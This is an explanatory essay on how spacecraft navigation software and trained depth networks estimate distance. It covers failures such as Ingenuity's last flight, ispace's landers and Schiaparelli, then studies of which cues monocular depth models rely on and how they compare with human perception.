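After Flight 6, the team updated the software to cope better with dropped images. According to Universe Today, the fix worked for the next 46 flights, until Flight 53 in 2023 lost more images than the update allowed for. A program called LAND_NOW ended that flight after 74 seconds. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, explains in *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* that the program lands the helicopter as soon as possible if any of a few dozen abnormal conditions occurs. LAND_NOW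 had been on board since the first flight, yet on Flight 6 the helicopter flew on, swinging, to its planned landing area. The engineers strongly suspected the cause of the Flight 53 fault but had not proved it when they wrote the account that Mars Daily republished.

### Too little input: Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity's camera could not measure distance, so its filter used an altimeter to set the scale, as *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes. To save computing power, the filter assumed that the ground was flat, with every feature at the distance implied by the altimeter reading, according to The Robot Report. The first flights were over ground whose height varied by only about 10% of the flight height, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JPL*.

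A variation of that size causes a modest error. Suppose the helicopter flies at 4 m/s with an altimeter reading of 10 m, while the camera tracks pebbles on a ripple 1 m high. The pebbles are 9 m below the camera, so they cross the image faster than pebbles on flat ground would. Software that uses the 10 m reading calculates a speed of 4 × 10 / 9, or about 4.4 m/s.

The filter also needed features to track. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers had designed the filter for flat, pebbly terrain and five test flights. By early 2024, after more than 70 flights, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features.

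Travis Brown, the Ingenuity team's chief engineer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that navigation problems had begun on Flight 70, though they were no worse than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed it was designed for, with no apparent damage.

Flight 72, on January 18, 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop to determine the helicopter's location. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after takeoff. At around 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough features to track, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. The team regained contact the next day. Pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

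Ingenuity had landed safely on Flight 6 after ignoring its camera for only the last moments of the descent. On Flight 72, roughly 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the landing, which gave inertial errors more time to accumulate. The actual error in the software's tilt estimate is unknown, but an error of 1 degree would make its estimate of sideways acceleration wrong by about 0.065 m/s², which is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²) times the sine of 1 degree. The calculated speed would then be wrong by 0.13 m/s after 2 seconds and by nearly 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds, which is more than the 0.5 m/s the helicopter was designed to survive.

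In the scenario investigators consider most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed. The impact made it pitch and roll so abruptly that all four blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook hard enough to tear off the rest of one blade, and the resulting demand for power cut off communication.

Grip, who presented these findings, cautioned that the data fit several scenarios. Bland terrain may have combined with steep local slopes. The blades may also have broken just before landing, because of fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71. The team abandoned its early theory that the blades struck the ground, because all four broke at the same weak point, which suggests that they carried similar loads. The loss of trackable features is therefore much better established than the order of events around touchdown.

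### Too little input: ispace's 2025 Moon lander

A poorly performing sensor can leave software without enough input even over easy terrain. On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo-based company ispace tried to land a spacecraft called Resilience on the Moon. The craft was supposed to measure its altitude with a laser rangefinder, which times the return of a light pulse. *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025) reports that the rangefinder produced no altitude reading until Resilience was less than half a mile (800 m) above the surface, much later than planned.

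Resilience could not slow down in time. It sent its last transmission from 193 m above the surface while travelling at 42 m/s, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*. If it was moving straight down, stopping in the remaining distance would have required a deceleration of 42² / (2 × 193), or 4.6 m/s². Because its engines also had to counter lunar gravity, they would have needed to produce thrust of almost four times the lander's weight on the Moon.

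ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder hardware was at fault and ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system. It found no sign that the sensor was mounted in the wrong direction or that the lander was tilted abnormally. The remaining explanations are that the rangefinder deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. The design assumption that failed was about the sensor's range.

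Software can easily detect a missing reading. This helps a helicopter, which can land early, but a lander already falling towards the Moon needs another way to measure its altitude.

### How a gate decides which readings to trust

Because sensors sometimes give false readings, many navigation filters include a gate, a rule that discards any reading too far from the predicted value. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, describe the usual test. Here it is for a single altitude reading, with invented numbers:

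1. The filter predicts the reading from its latest estimates of position and speed. Suppose it predicts 6,000 m.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. If the rangefinder gives 6,080 m, the difference is 80 m.
3. It calculates how large a difference to expect. If its own altitude estimate is typically wrong by 100 m and the sensor by 10 m, the expected spread is √(100² + 10²), or about 100 m.
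4. It divides the difference by the expected spread and compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the gate accepts any reading within about 300 m of the prediction, so this one passes and the filter uses it to correct the altitude.

If the errors follow a bell curve and the filter has the right values for both uncertainties, this gate rejects only about 0.3% of good readings. But it measures only how far apart a reading and a prediction are, so it can reject a reading because the reading is bad, the prediction is bad or the expected spread is too small.

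*Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* (2024) notes that a delay can also make a gate reject an otherwise accurate measurement from a fast-moving vehicle. If the gate keeps accepting delayed measurements instead, their errors can build up until the estimate is useless.

Still, removing the gate would expose the filter to every sensor fault. JPL engineers working on later Mars helicopters found that a gate on range readings let their software work out the scale of the helicopter's surroundings even over ground that clearly violated the flat-terrain assumption.

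### Correct input rejected: HAKUTO-R Mission 1

Two years before Resilience, ispace lost its first lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, because a gate rejected correct readings. The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km on April 26, 2023, Japanese time, toward a target inside Atlas crater.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) attributes the altitude readings only to "onboard sensors". At the company's briefing, which SpaceNews reported, its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, identified the sensor as a laser rangefinder. The lander also calculated its altitude from inertial measurements, and at first the two agreed.

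The rangefinder and the inertial sensors stopped agreeing when the lander crossed the rim of the crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away, so the rangefinder correctly measured a sudden 3 km increase in height above the surface. The inertial sensors measured only the lander's own motion, which had not changed. In the example above, a difference of 3,000 m would be 30 times the expected spread. The lander's software classified the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its data from then on. ispace had included this rule to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed.

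A gate of this kind can keep rejecting correct readings indefinitely. A rejected reading does not correct the estimate, so the next prediction is just as wrong and the next correct reading is rejected too. In a well-tuned filter, the expected spread grows while readings are rejected, which slowly widens the gate, but this can take too long. If the filter initially puts the typical error in its altitude estimate at 100 m and raises that figure by 1 m every second, the gate will not accept a reading 3,000 m from the prediction for about 15 minutes. A filter that underestimates how fast its errors grow will take longer.

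ispace's account does not specify whether its software tested every new reading or stopped testing after the first failure. Jatan Mehta, a space writer, presumes in *Moon Monday #129* that it kept rejecting them because it had classified the rangefinder as failed. In either case, no correct altitude reached the filter.

Carpenter and D'Souza recommend ways to escape such a loop. Operators should be able to force the filter to use a type of measurement even if the gate would reject it. If the filter is rejecting data because its stated uncertainty has become too small, they can reset the uncertainty and keep the current estimates. Both remedies require a person or another program to recognise that the sensor is right.

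At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its calculated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. The 3 km cliff accounts for only part of this error. Inertial errors may have added to it after the software blocked the rangefinder, though ispace does not give a breakdown. At 1 m/s, the lander would have needed about 83 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel first, fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity would end at about 127 m/s.

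The gate would have been less risky at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, the point at which engineers normally settle a design. Ujiie said the new site would bring more benefit to the company and its customers. By Mehta's account, ispace chose the final target only about a month before the launch in December 2022. The company had simulated many landings, but not with an adequate representation of the terrain on the approach to Atlas. The change of route was enough to make the gate's assumption false, without any change to its code being needed.

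ispace accepted responsibility for the failure, although another company, Draper, had developed the landing software. Ujiie linked the fault to the requirements that ispace had set for it.

### A correct reading combined with a wrong angle: Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on October 19, 2016, after its software used a sensor reading despite its conflict with other data. The reading was correct, but the software combined it with a corrupted estimate of the lander's tilt.

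*EXOMARS 2016*, the agency's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the error to the opening of the parachute, when the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor signalled that it had reached its maximum. While the signal lasted, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. This threw off its estimate of the lander's angle by about 165 degrees, as if the craft were almost upside down.

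The radar altimeter started up later and worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, so the software had to convert this distance into height:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

For a lander hanging almost straight down, the cosine of its angle from vertical is close to 1, so the altitude is nearly equal to the distance. The formula was correct, but the erroneous angle of 165 degrees has a cosine of −0.97, which turned a distance of 3.7 km into an altitude of −3.6 km.

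The software detected that the radar and inertial measurements disagreed. After more than 5 seconds of disagreement, it began using the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without radar was impossible. They had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong angle, so the program did not check the angle. The disagreement between the two estimates did not show which one was wrong, as with the size and ground formulas for a pedestrian.

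After calculating a negative altitude, the software released the parachute and fired the thrusters. It was programmed to switch them off once the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a limit. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram, which more than offsets the kinetic energy of a lander moving at 150 m/s. The thrusters therefore stopped after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

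The engineers believed the sensor's signal would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when they accepted the unit. It lasted about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). At the same rate of error, a 15-millisecond signal would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees in the angle and only 0.1% in the altitude. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

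The fast swinging was also foreseeable. The computer model used to plan the landing left out changes in the parachute's area as it opened. NASA's more detailed simulations later produced many cases in which the swinging exceeded the sensor's limit.

### Whether these failures were orderly and visible

In each of the lander cases, investigators could connect a particular input or rule to the crash. ESA reproduced Schiaparelli's error in a simulation, and the inquiry found that the software had behaved as its specification required. People often say that engineered systems fail in an orderly, visible way, and these cases partly support the claim about order. But an orderly sequence of steps can still turn a small difference in conditions into a large difference in outcome.

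Errors in the distance formulas from the previous section mostly grow gradually, so a slightly shorter child causes a slightly larger error. A gate adds a sharp boundary. With the example numbers, the filter accepts a 290 m drop in the ground and corrects its altitude estimate, but rejects a 310 m drop and may never correct it. Schiaparelli's formula had another boundary at 90 degrees. An angle wrong by 80 degrees would have given an altitude that was much too low but still positive, while one wrong by 100 degrees would have given a negative altitude.

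The failures varied more in how easy they were to detect. Ingenuity's Flight 6 was recognisably abnormal from its tilting and power use, and the warning signs became clearer over the helicopter's last three flights. Schiaparelli's software calculated a negative altitude, which was physically impossible, but had no rule for rejecting such values. HAKUTO-R Mission 1 came closest to a silent failure, meaning a wrong estimate delivered with no sign that anything is wrong. Its software registered a fault, but in the sensor that was working. ispace confirmed that the operation had matched expectations up to the scheduled landing time.

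More checks would reveal some of these failures, but each check depends on its own design assumptions. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended rejecting negative altitudes, which is safe as long as the software measures altitude from the ground below. It also recommended checking for implausibly large changes, since a lander cannot go from 3.7 km up to below ground in one second. Applied too broadly, the second check would repeat ispace's mistake, because a rangefinder crossing the edge of a crater can correctly measure a jump of 3 km.

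## How a trained network judges distance, and where it goes wrong

After each lander crash, investigators could look up the rule that had failed. Nobody writes the rule a depth network uses, so researchers have to infer it by changing the images and measuring how the estimates change. Early experiments found a rule much like one an engineer would write, including the assumption that the ground is flat. Newer networks handle many more kinds of scene and camera. When they fail badly, they usually misjudge the scene's scale but still get its shape right.

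### What training leaves open

Engineers can train a depth network on images paired with measured distances. Liu and colleagues also describe self-supervised methods, which don't need those measurements. MonoDepth, a network that Clément Godard and colleagues published in 2017, learned from pairs of images taken by two cameras mounted side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones do. MonoDepth received one image and output a shift for every pixel. A program used the shifts to reconstruct the other image, and the loss measured how much the reconstruction differed from the real image. Because the distance between the cameras is fixed, a simple formula converts the shifts into metres.

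With either method, the loss depends only on the network's output, so any cue that gives the right output will do. In driving images, several cues usually give the same output. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above a flat road films a car 1.5 m tall. The car's image height is h = f × H / Z, and its tyres touch the road y = f × Y / Z below the horizon, where H is the car's height, Y the camera's height and Z the distance. Dividing one by the other gives

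h / y = H / Y

The distance cancels out. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, both quantities are 150 pixels at 10 m and 50 pixels at 30 m. A network could learn to use either one with the same loss, and tests on ordinary driving images would not show which it used.

### Pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon separated the two cues by editing photographs. They first tested only MonoDepth, and only on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes filmed from a car. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty stretches of road in others, keeping each car in a plausible lane. They then simulated moving each car away in small steps, up to three times its original distance, in three ways:

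- The car shrank and its point of contact with the road moved towards the horizon, as in reality.
- The contact point moved, but the car stayed the same size.
- The car shrank, but the contact point stayed where it was.

When both cues changed, MonoDepth's distance estimates stayed close to the correct values, so the editing itself caused little error. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed it but were slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change at all, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size.

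Vertical position indicates distance only if the camera's angle is known, so van Dijk and de Croon also tested whether MonoDepth could detect changes in pitch, the camera's up-and-down tilt. In ordinary KITTI images, the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way as the car rocks. They found the horizon implied by each depth map by extending the estimated road surface to infinity. For every pixel that the true horizon moved, the implied one moved by only 0.60 pixels on average. The true horizon came from laser data over a small range of angles, and measurement problems could have affected this figure, so they also cropped the images at different heights to imitate tilts of 2 to 3 degrees. The implied horizon then moved by 0.71 pixels for every pixel of true movement. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed with the tilt. When they rotated the images sideways, the road in the depth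 map again tilted less than it should have.

A partial correction for tilt is better than none. If the nose of a car dips by 1 degree, the ground formula with a fixed horizon puts a child who is 20 m away at 26 m. A network that used the same formula but corrected for 71% of the dip would put the child at about 21.5 m. Nobody chose the 71%, whereas an engineer who corrects for tilt can choose how much to correct and document it.

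### The fridge and the dog

Because the ground formula doesn't need an object's size, it should work for any object that stands on the road. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog into the images. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in place of both objects. After they painted a dark shadow under each one, both appeared as obstacles, although the depth map showed the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

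In the published version, van Dijk and de Croon tested which visual features the network relied on. When they removed the inside of a car, its estimated depth hardly changed, but when they removed its bottom edge, the network detected two thin objects where the car's sides had been. They then pasted in shapes with bottom edges of varying thickness and brightness. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave an average distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Colour mattered little, as converting the images to greyscale raised the average relative error only from 12.4% to 13.0%.

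MonoDepth had therefore learned something close to the ground formula, including its assumptions of flat ground and a nearly fixed camera. It had also learned to find a car's contact point by looking for the dark shadow beneath it, which nearly every car in KITTI has. Mobileye's engineers used the same shadow in the system described earlier, but they knew it would be missing at night and wrote a separate rule for headlights. Nobody had stated the conditions MonoDepth depended on, and its accuracy on KITTI could not reveal them because KITTI images almost always meet them.

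### The same test on other networks

The published version repeated the pasted-car test on three more networks, one trained on video and another partly on measured distances. None of the four changed its estimate when only the size of the car changed, and all four underestimated changes in pitch and roll. Van Dijk and de Croon suggested that the training images may have varied too little, or that the design of the networks may have been responsible. All four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image but not at every scale.

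In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer and Wünsche (2023) ran the test on DPT, a network with a different design. DPT is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Shrinking a car without moving it still did not change DPT's estimate. But DPT relied less on position than MonoDepth, and its estimates were more accurate when size and position changed together. It also followed changes in pitch better and detected the fridge without a shadow. These improvements may come from DPT's training rather than its design, because it had trained on a much larger and more varied set of images before its final training on KITTI.

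More varied training does help with changes in camera angle. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes* (2021) compared networks trained on level, pitched and rolled views of rooms. Networks whose training included rolled views kept their accuracy across all the roll angles tested, and the same was true for pitch. Including pitched views mattered more than including rolled ones.

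*GVDepth* (2024) notes that if a network relied on size instead of position, its distance estimates would depend on the typical sizes of objects in the training scenes. *DepthCues* (2024) tests networks for a longer list of human depth cues, and *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets size against position in models that combine vision and language.

### Why one image does not fix the scale

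In the work with MonoDepth and KITTI, every image came from much the same camera. Newer networks have the harder task of estimating distances in metres from photographs taken by any camera. Geometry alone is not enough to determine those distances.

A single image doesn't determine the size of the whole scene, so a nearby toddler and a more distant adult can look equally tall. Many networks therefore estimate only relative depth, which gives the scene's proportions but not distances in metres. The metric scale is the factor that converts relative depth into metres. To find it, a network needs something of known size in the scene, such as a door or a person.

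The other is the focal length. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, show exactly how it is confounded with depth. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image. If the camera zooms in by a factor s, the position becomes

s × f × X / Z = f × X / (Z / s)

The right-hand side describes an unzoomed photograph of a scene squashed towards the camera by the factor s. The two photographs are identical pixel for pixel. With a zoom of 2, a car 4.5 m long looks like one 2.25 m long at half the distance. Its width and height are still plausible, so knowing the usual width of a car doesn't help. A network has to detect that the car is too short from front to back, or that the corners of a building are no longer right angles. A picture showing only a flat wall facing the camera contains no such evidence.

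### Three ways to handle the focal length

The simplest way to train one network for different cameras is to give it the focal length, usually by converting every image to a standard "canonical" camera. *Depth Any Camera* (Guo, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. An adult looks equally tall in an image taken from 10 m with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and in one taken from 20 m with 2,000 pixels. Before training, software multiplies each true distance by the canonical focal length divided by the actual one. If the canonical focal length is 1,000 pixels, both distances become 10 m, so the network does not have to learn two answers for the same picture. When the trained network is used with the second camera, the software reverses the step, multiplying the network's estimate of 10 m by 2,000 / 1,000 to get 20 m.

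When the focal length is unknown, a network can estimate it from the image. Other networks predict distance in metres directly from the pixels, without using the focal length.

Noor and Arifin compared the three approaches with digital zoom. They cropped 800 photographs and enlarged the crops to full size, which moves nothing in the scene, so the estimated distances should stay the same. They summarised each model's response with an exponent α:

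new estimate = old estimate × s^(−α)

The correct α is 0. An α of 1 means the model treats zooming in as moving closer. The table applies the median exponents to a point that a model places 30 m away before a threefold zoom.

| Model | Information about the camera | α | Estimate after the zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (small) | None | 0.95 | 11 m |
| ZoeDepth | None | 0.61 | 15 m |
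| Depth Pro | Its own estimate | 0.31 | 21 m |
| MoGe-2 (small) | Its own estimate | 0.36 | 20 m |
| UniDepthV2 (small) | Its own estimate | 0.34 | 21 m |
| Metric3D v2 (small) | The correct focal length | −0.07 | 32 m |
| Metric3D v2 (small) | The focal length before the zoom | 0.93 | 11 m |

The last row shows the same mistake as resizing images without updating the focal length. A model that relies on the old focal length does about as badly as one that doesn't use the camera's parameters.

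Blur from enlarging the crop didn't cause the error. Blurring the images equally without zooming changed Depth Anything V2's estimates by only 1.3%, and a real zoom lens produced a similar error to digital zoom. Noor and Arifin attribute the error to apparent size, but zooming also moves contact points away from the horizon. If the horizon is in the middle of the picture, a twofold zoom doubles both h and y, and both formulas halve the distance. Unlike the test with pasted cars, the zoom test therefore can't separate the two cues, so its result needn't contradict the finding that networks ignore size.

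Models that estimate the focal length do better, but their estimates respond too weakly. After a threefold zoom they rose by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05. Noor and Arifin explain this with a statistical model. Suppose the logarithm of the focal length varies across the training cameras with variance τ² around an average μ. An image provides evidence x about this logarithm, with an error of variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

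μ + ρ × (x − μ), where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, ρ is one half, and a fourfold increase in focal length only doubles the estimate. Training to reduce the average error therefore pulls estimates towards values typical of the cameras in the training set. Reversing this shrinkage almost eliminated Depth Pro's zoom error, with little loss of accuracy on normal photographs. For another model, DA3-Nested, the reversal also amplified the noise and made the estimates less accurate.

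Giving these two models the true focal length also removed the zoom error, but it made them less accurate on normal photographs. Depth Pro's typical scale error rose from a factor of about 1.15 to 1.21, and DA3-Nested's from about 1.10 to 1.36. Other errors in each model had apparently been offsetting the errors in its focal length estimate.

Noor and Arifin also tried training Depth Anything V2 to give consistent estimates across zooms. On KITTI, this reduced α from 1.03 to 0.18. But the model had learned to detect zoom from blur, because an enlarged crop is blurrier than the original. Blurring alone changed its estimates by 29.6%, compared with 1.1% before the training. Adding a penalty for responding to blur reduced this change to 4.9% and α to 0.05, but the average relative error on normal KITTI images rose from 13.8% to 17.5%.

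### Wide-angle cameras

Fisheye and 360-degree cameras, which many robots use to see in all directions, don't follow the pinhole equation, so correcting the focal length isn't enough. Straight lines appear curved, and the distortion depends on where an object is in the image. Software can flatten part of a fisheye image into a normal one, but this discards much of the view.

Guo and colleagues instead convert every image to a grid of latitude and longitude, like a world map. Ordinary photographs cover small patches of this grid. During training, the software also places them near the top and bottom, where the grid stretches them most. This imitates the distorted parts of wide-angle images, so the network can then handle fisheye and 360-degree images even though its training set contains none.

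However, the network needed separate versions for indoor and outdoor scenes. *UniDAC* (Ganesan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that depths reach about 10 m indoors and 80 m outdoors. It scored both versions by the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. One indoor version scored 85.4% on indoor fisheye images but 24.5% on outdoor ones. The corresponding outdoor version scored 82.2% outdoors and 10.9% indoors. A single version trained on both kinds of scene scored 65.8% indoors and 70.8% outdoors.

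UniDAC estimates relative depth and scale in separate steps, and a single version scored 91.8% indoors and 83.6% outdoors. Part of this gain must come from other changes, such as a different underlying network. Ganesan and colleagues compared smaller models that differed only in whether they separated the two estimates, and found that separation raised the score from 78.2% to 79.2% indoors and from 56.3% to 62.2% outdoors.

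### Eleven models in everyday scenes

A model with a high average score can still fail completely on some images. In November 2026, *What the Averages Hide* reported image-by-image results for 11 recent models on 4,406 photographs from seven public datasets. Seven of the models can run with or without the true focal length and were tested both ways. The other four require it, so there were 18 evaluations.

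An image counts as a failure if fewer than half of its measured pixels have an estimate within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. To separate errors of scale from errors of shape, the evaluation divides the true distance by the estimate at each pixel, takes the median of these ratios and multiplies the whole depth map by it. Suppose three objects are 2, 4 and 6 m away, and a model places them at 3, 6 and 9 m. The image fails, but multiplying by two thirds corrects every distance, so only the scale was wrong. If the model had placed them at 2, 4 and 2 m, no single factor would correct all three distances.

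With each dataset weighted equally, failure rates ranged from 7.7% of images for a model called MoGe-3 with the true focal length to 44.0% for Depth Pro without it. Across all the evaluations, 78.8% of failures had the right shape and only the wrong scale. After the correction, 98.3% of failed images passed. The 98.3% figure somewhat overstates how accurately the models predict shape, because the correction uses the true distances and an image can pass with almost half its pixels wrong in shape, whereas a scale error of more than 25% fails the whole image.

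The failures were concentrated in a few datasets. The table counts failures among the 11 models when each had the true focal length.

| Dataset | Scenes | Images | No model failed | At least 6 of 11 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Driving | 652 | 92.8% | 0% |
| NYUv2 | Indoor | 654 | 92.2% | 0.3% |
| iBims-1 | Indoor | 100 | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| DDAD | Driving | 1,000 | 38.0% | 0.3% |
| ETH3D | Indoor and outdoor | 454 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
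| DIODE | Indoor and outdoor | 771 | 0% | 20.4% |
| HAMMER | Tabletops | 775 | 9.8% | 28.1% |

In HAMMER, a robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. On the 371 matched pairs, the average failure rate was 49% for the empty table and 30% with objects. The models also estimated the scale of the background more accurately when objects were present. All 11 models failed on the same ten HAMMER images, all of which showed an empty table. On those images MoGe-2 overestimated distances by a factor of 1.6 to 4.0, so a robot arm could hit a table that its software had estimated to be well out of reach.

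Posters were associated with the opposite error. In four recordings of boards covered with printed patterns, all 11 models underestimated distance, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, but reproduced the boards' shape almost perfectly. A poster can show an object at any size, so a network that relies on familiar sizes may misjudge its distance. This explanation is unproven, because the recordings with and without posters also differed in camera movement. The scene clearly mattered more than the model. Across eight recordings of boards with and without patterns, differences between recordings accounted for 84% of the variation in average scale error, and differences between models for 7%.

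Trained networks also tend to underestimate distances to large, faraway things. *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* (2026) found that current models make distant landmarks too small and place them too close to the camera. Its remedy was to train MoGe-2 further on a new dataset that includes such scenes. The resulting model was slightly less accurate than MoGe-2 on the seven everyday datasets, according to figures cited in *What the Averages Hide*.

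A model can also be right because its errors cancel. MA-DepthMap was correct on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that at least nine of the models failed. It was the only model that tended to underestimate distances in HAMMER, and this offset whatever made the others overestimate them. Adding objects to the table shortened its estimates further and slightly increased its scale error.

Supplying the true focal length cut MoGe-2's failure rate from 20.5% to 8.1%, but it didn't improve the predicted shapes, and it made the predicted scale less accurate on some datasets. Larger models usually had smaller errors, but even the largest version of each model failed on at least 8.0% of images. These rates depend heavily on the choice of scenes, since HAMMER covers only seven scenes and DIODE six.

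### Scale errors in a formula and in a network

When a formula assumes the wrong height for a pedestrian, it multiplies the distance by a factor that an engineer can calculate in advance. A network's scale error also multiplies the distance, but the factor depends on what is in the image, and so far researchers have had to measure it. Correcting a model's average error doesn't remove this variation. Given the true focal length, MoGe-2 had an average scale error close to zero on DIODE, but it still failed on 19.1% of the images because it overestimated the scale in some and underestimated it in others.

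The network's errors are also harder to detect than the ground formula's. A tilted camera can make the formula give a negative distance, which software can reject. A depth map with the wrong scale still has an estimate for nearly every pixel, flat walls, and objects in the correct order of distance, so software that checks only whether the shapes fit together will accept it. One known length in the scene or one laser rangefinder reading would reveal the error and largely correct it, but the robot would need a new reference whenever the scale changed.

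A scale error cancels out of the time to contact only if it stays constant. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, from 4 m away to 3 m. At 4 m, a poster fills the view and causes the network to estimate half the true distance. At 3 m, the poster is out of view and the network estimates the distance correctly. The estimates therefore rise from 2 m to 3 m, and the wall seems to be moving away.

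## What it means for machine perception to be human-like

People also judge distance from familiar sizes, so a network that misjudges the distance to a poster seems to make a human mistake. But "human-like" can mean that the network has access to the cues people use, that it gives those cues the same weight, or that it makes the same mistakes.

A network can have access to a cue without using it. MonoDepth's depth maps outline each car, so anyone could measure a car's image size from the network's output, yet shrinking the car in the image did not change its estimated distance.

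A network that processes still images could weigh an object's size against its height in the image just as people do, even though it lacks the cues people get from movement and a second eye. It could still make different mistakes from people. Suppose a person and a network both judge distance purely from familiar size, and a toy car 15 cm tall is 2 m away. The person would recognise a toy and place it at about 2 m, but a network trained only on full-size cars, about 1.5 m tall, would place it at about 20 m.

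A machine and a person can also make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. A formula that assumes everyone is 1.7 m tall overestimates the distance to a child, and so does a person who mistakes a child in fog for an adult.

### Finding human cues inside a network

*DepthCues* tests whether networks contain the information needed to use six cues that people rely on. It has one task for each.

| Cue | How it indicates distance | Task |
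|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Objects on the ground are farther away the closer they are to the horizon | Locate the horizon |
| Light and shadow | Shadows indicate an object's position and orientation | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Occlusion | A nearer object can hide part of a farther one | Decide whether an object is partly hidden |
| Perspective | Parallel lines converge with distance | Locate the point where they meet |
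| Size | An object of known size looks smaller when it is farther away | Decide which of two objects is really larger |
| Texture gradient | A pattern looks finer and denser farther away | Decide which of two patches of a surface is nearer |

The benchmark covers 20 vision models, many of which were never trained on depth. Each model processes the images with its weights frozen, and a probe, a small network, is trained to do the task from the model's internal activity. For questions about an object, the probe receives the average activity over the object's pixels. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activity must have contained the necessary information. The benchmark's creators tried a sample of the tasks themselves and got about 95% right.

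Depth Anything V2, a specialised depth network, had the highest average score, but no model did well on all six tasks. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and the image generator Stable Diffusion were both in the top five. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came last. MiDaS, although it was also trained on depth, scored below several models that were not.

Models with higher scores also tended to estimate depth better, but this does not show that they use the cues to estimate depth. A probe can extract information that helps with its own task but has no effect on the model's depth estimates. For example, a model might learn the relative sizes of cars and bicycles because this helps it tell them apart, without using those sizes to estimate depth. *DepthCues* concludes only that models may use these cues. Testing this requires changing a cue and seeing whether the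 depth estimate changes, as van Dijk and de Croon did with pasted cars.

A training experiment in *DepthCues* gives weak evidence that learning the cues helps a model estimate depth. A simple depth readout from DINOv2 was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 87.8% of pixels. After further training on the six tasks, the figure fell to 87.1%. Combining the features from before and after this training gave 88.5%, while combining the original features with random noise gave 87.6%. Some vision-language models represent depth internally but still answer questions about it wrongly.

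### How people weigh size

A soccer ball looks farther away than a tennis ball when their images on the retina are the same size, as Smeets, Weijs and Brenner (2022) note in *Familiarity with an Object's Size Influences the Perceived Size of Its Image*. A soccer ball is about 22 cm across and a tennis ball 6.7 cm, so someone who relied only on familiar size would judge the soccer ball to be 3.3 times as far away. Familiar size seems to have a weaker influence than that, since Thomson and Lacroix (2011), in *Examining the role of object size in judgments of lateral separation*, describe the effect found in earlier research as small but significant.

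Some of this effect may come from reasoning rather than perception. In *The Effect of Object Familiarity on the Perception of Size and Distance*, observers viewed images of familiar objects with one eye in the dark. Their answers were consistent with perceiving the objects as the wrong size and inferring the distance from that. For example, someone who sees a strangely small chair may conclude that it is far away.

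When people don't know an object's size, they can still judge some sizes more likely than others. Battaglia, Kersten and Schrater (2011), in *How Haptic Size Sensations Improve Distance Perception*, model this with logarithms, which turn the ratio of size to distance into a difference. In their model of an ideal observer, the weight of image size is

weight = σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_S² + σ_h²)

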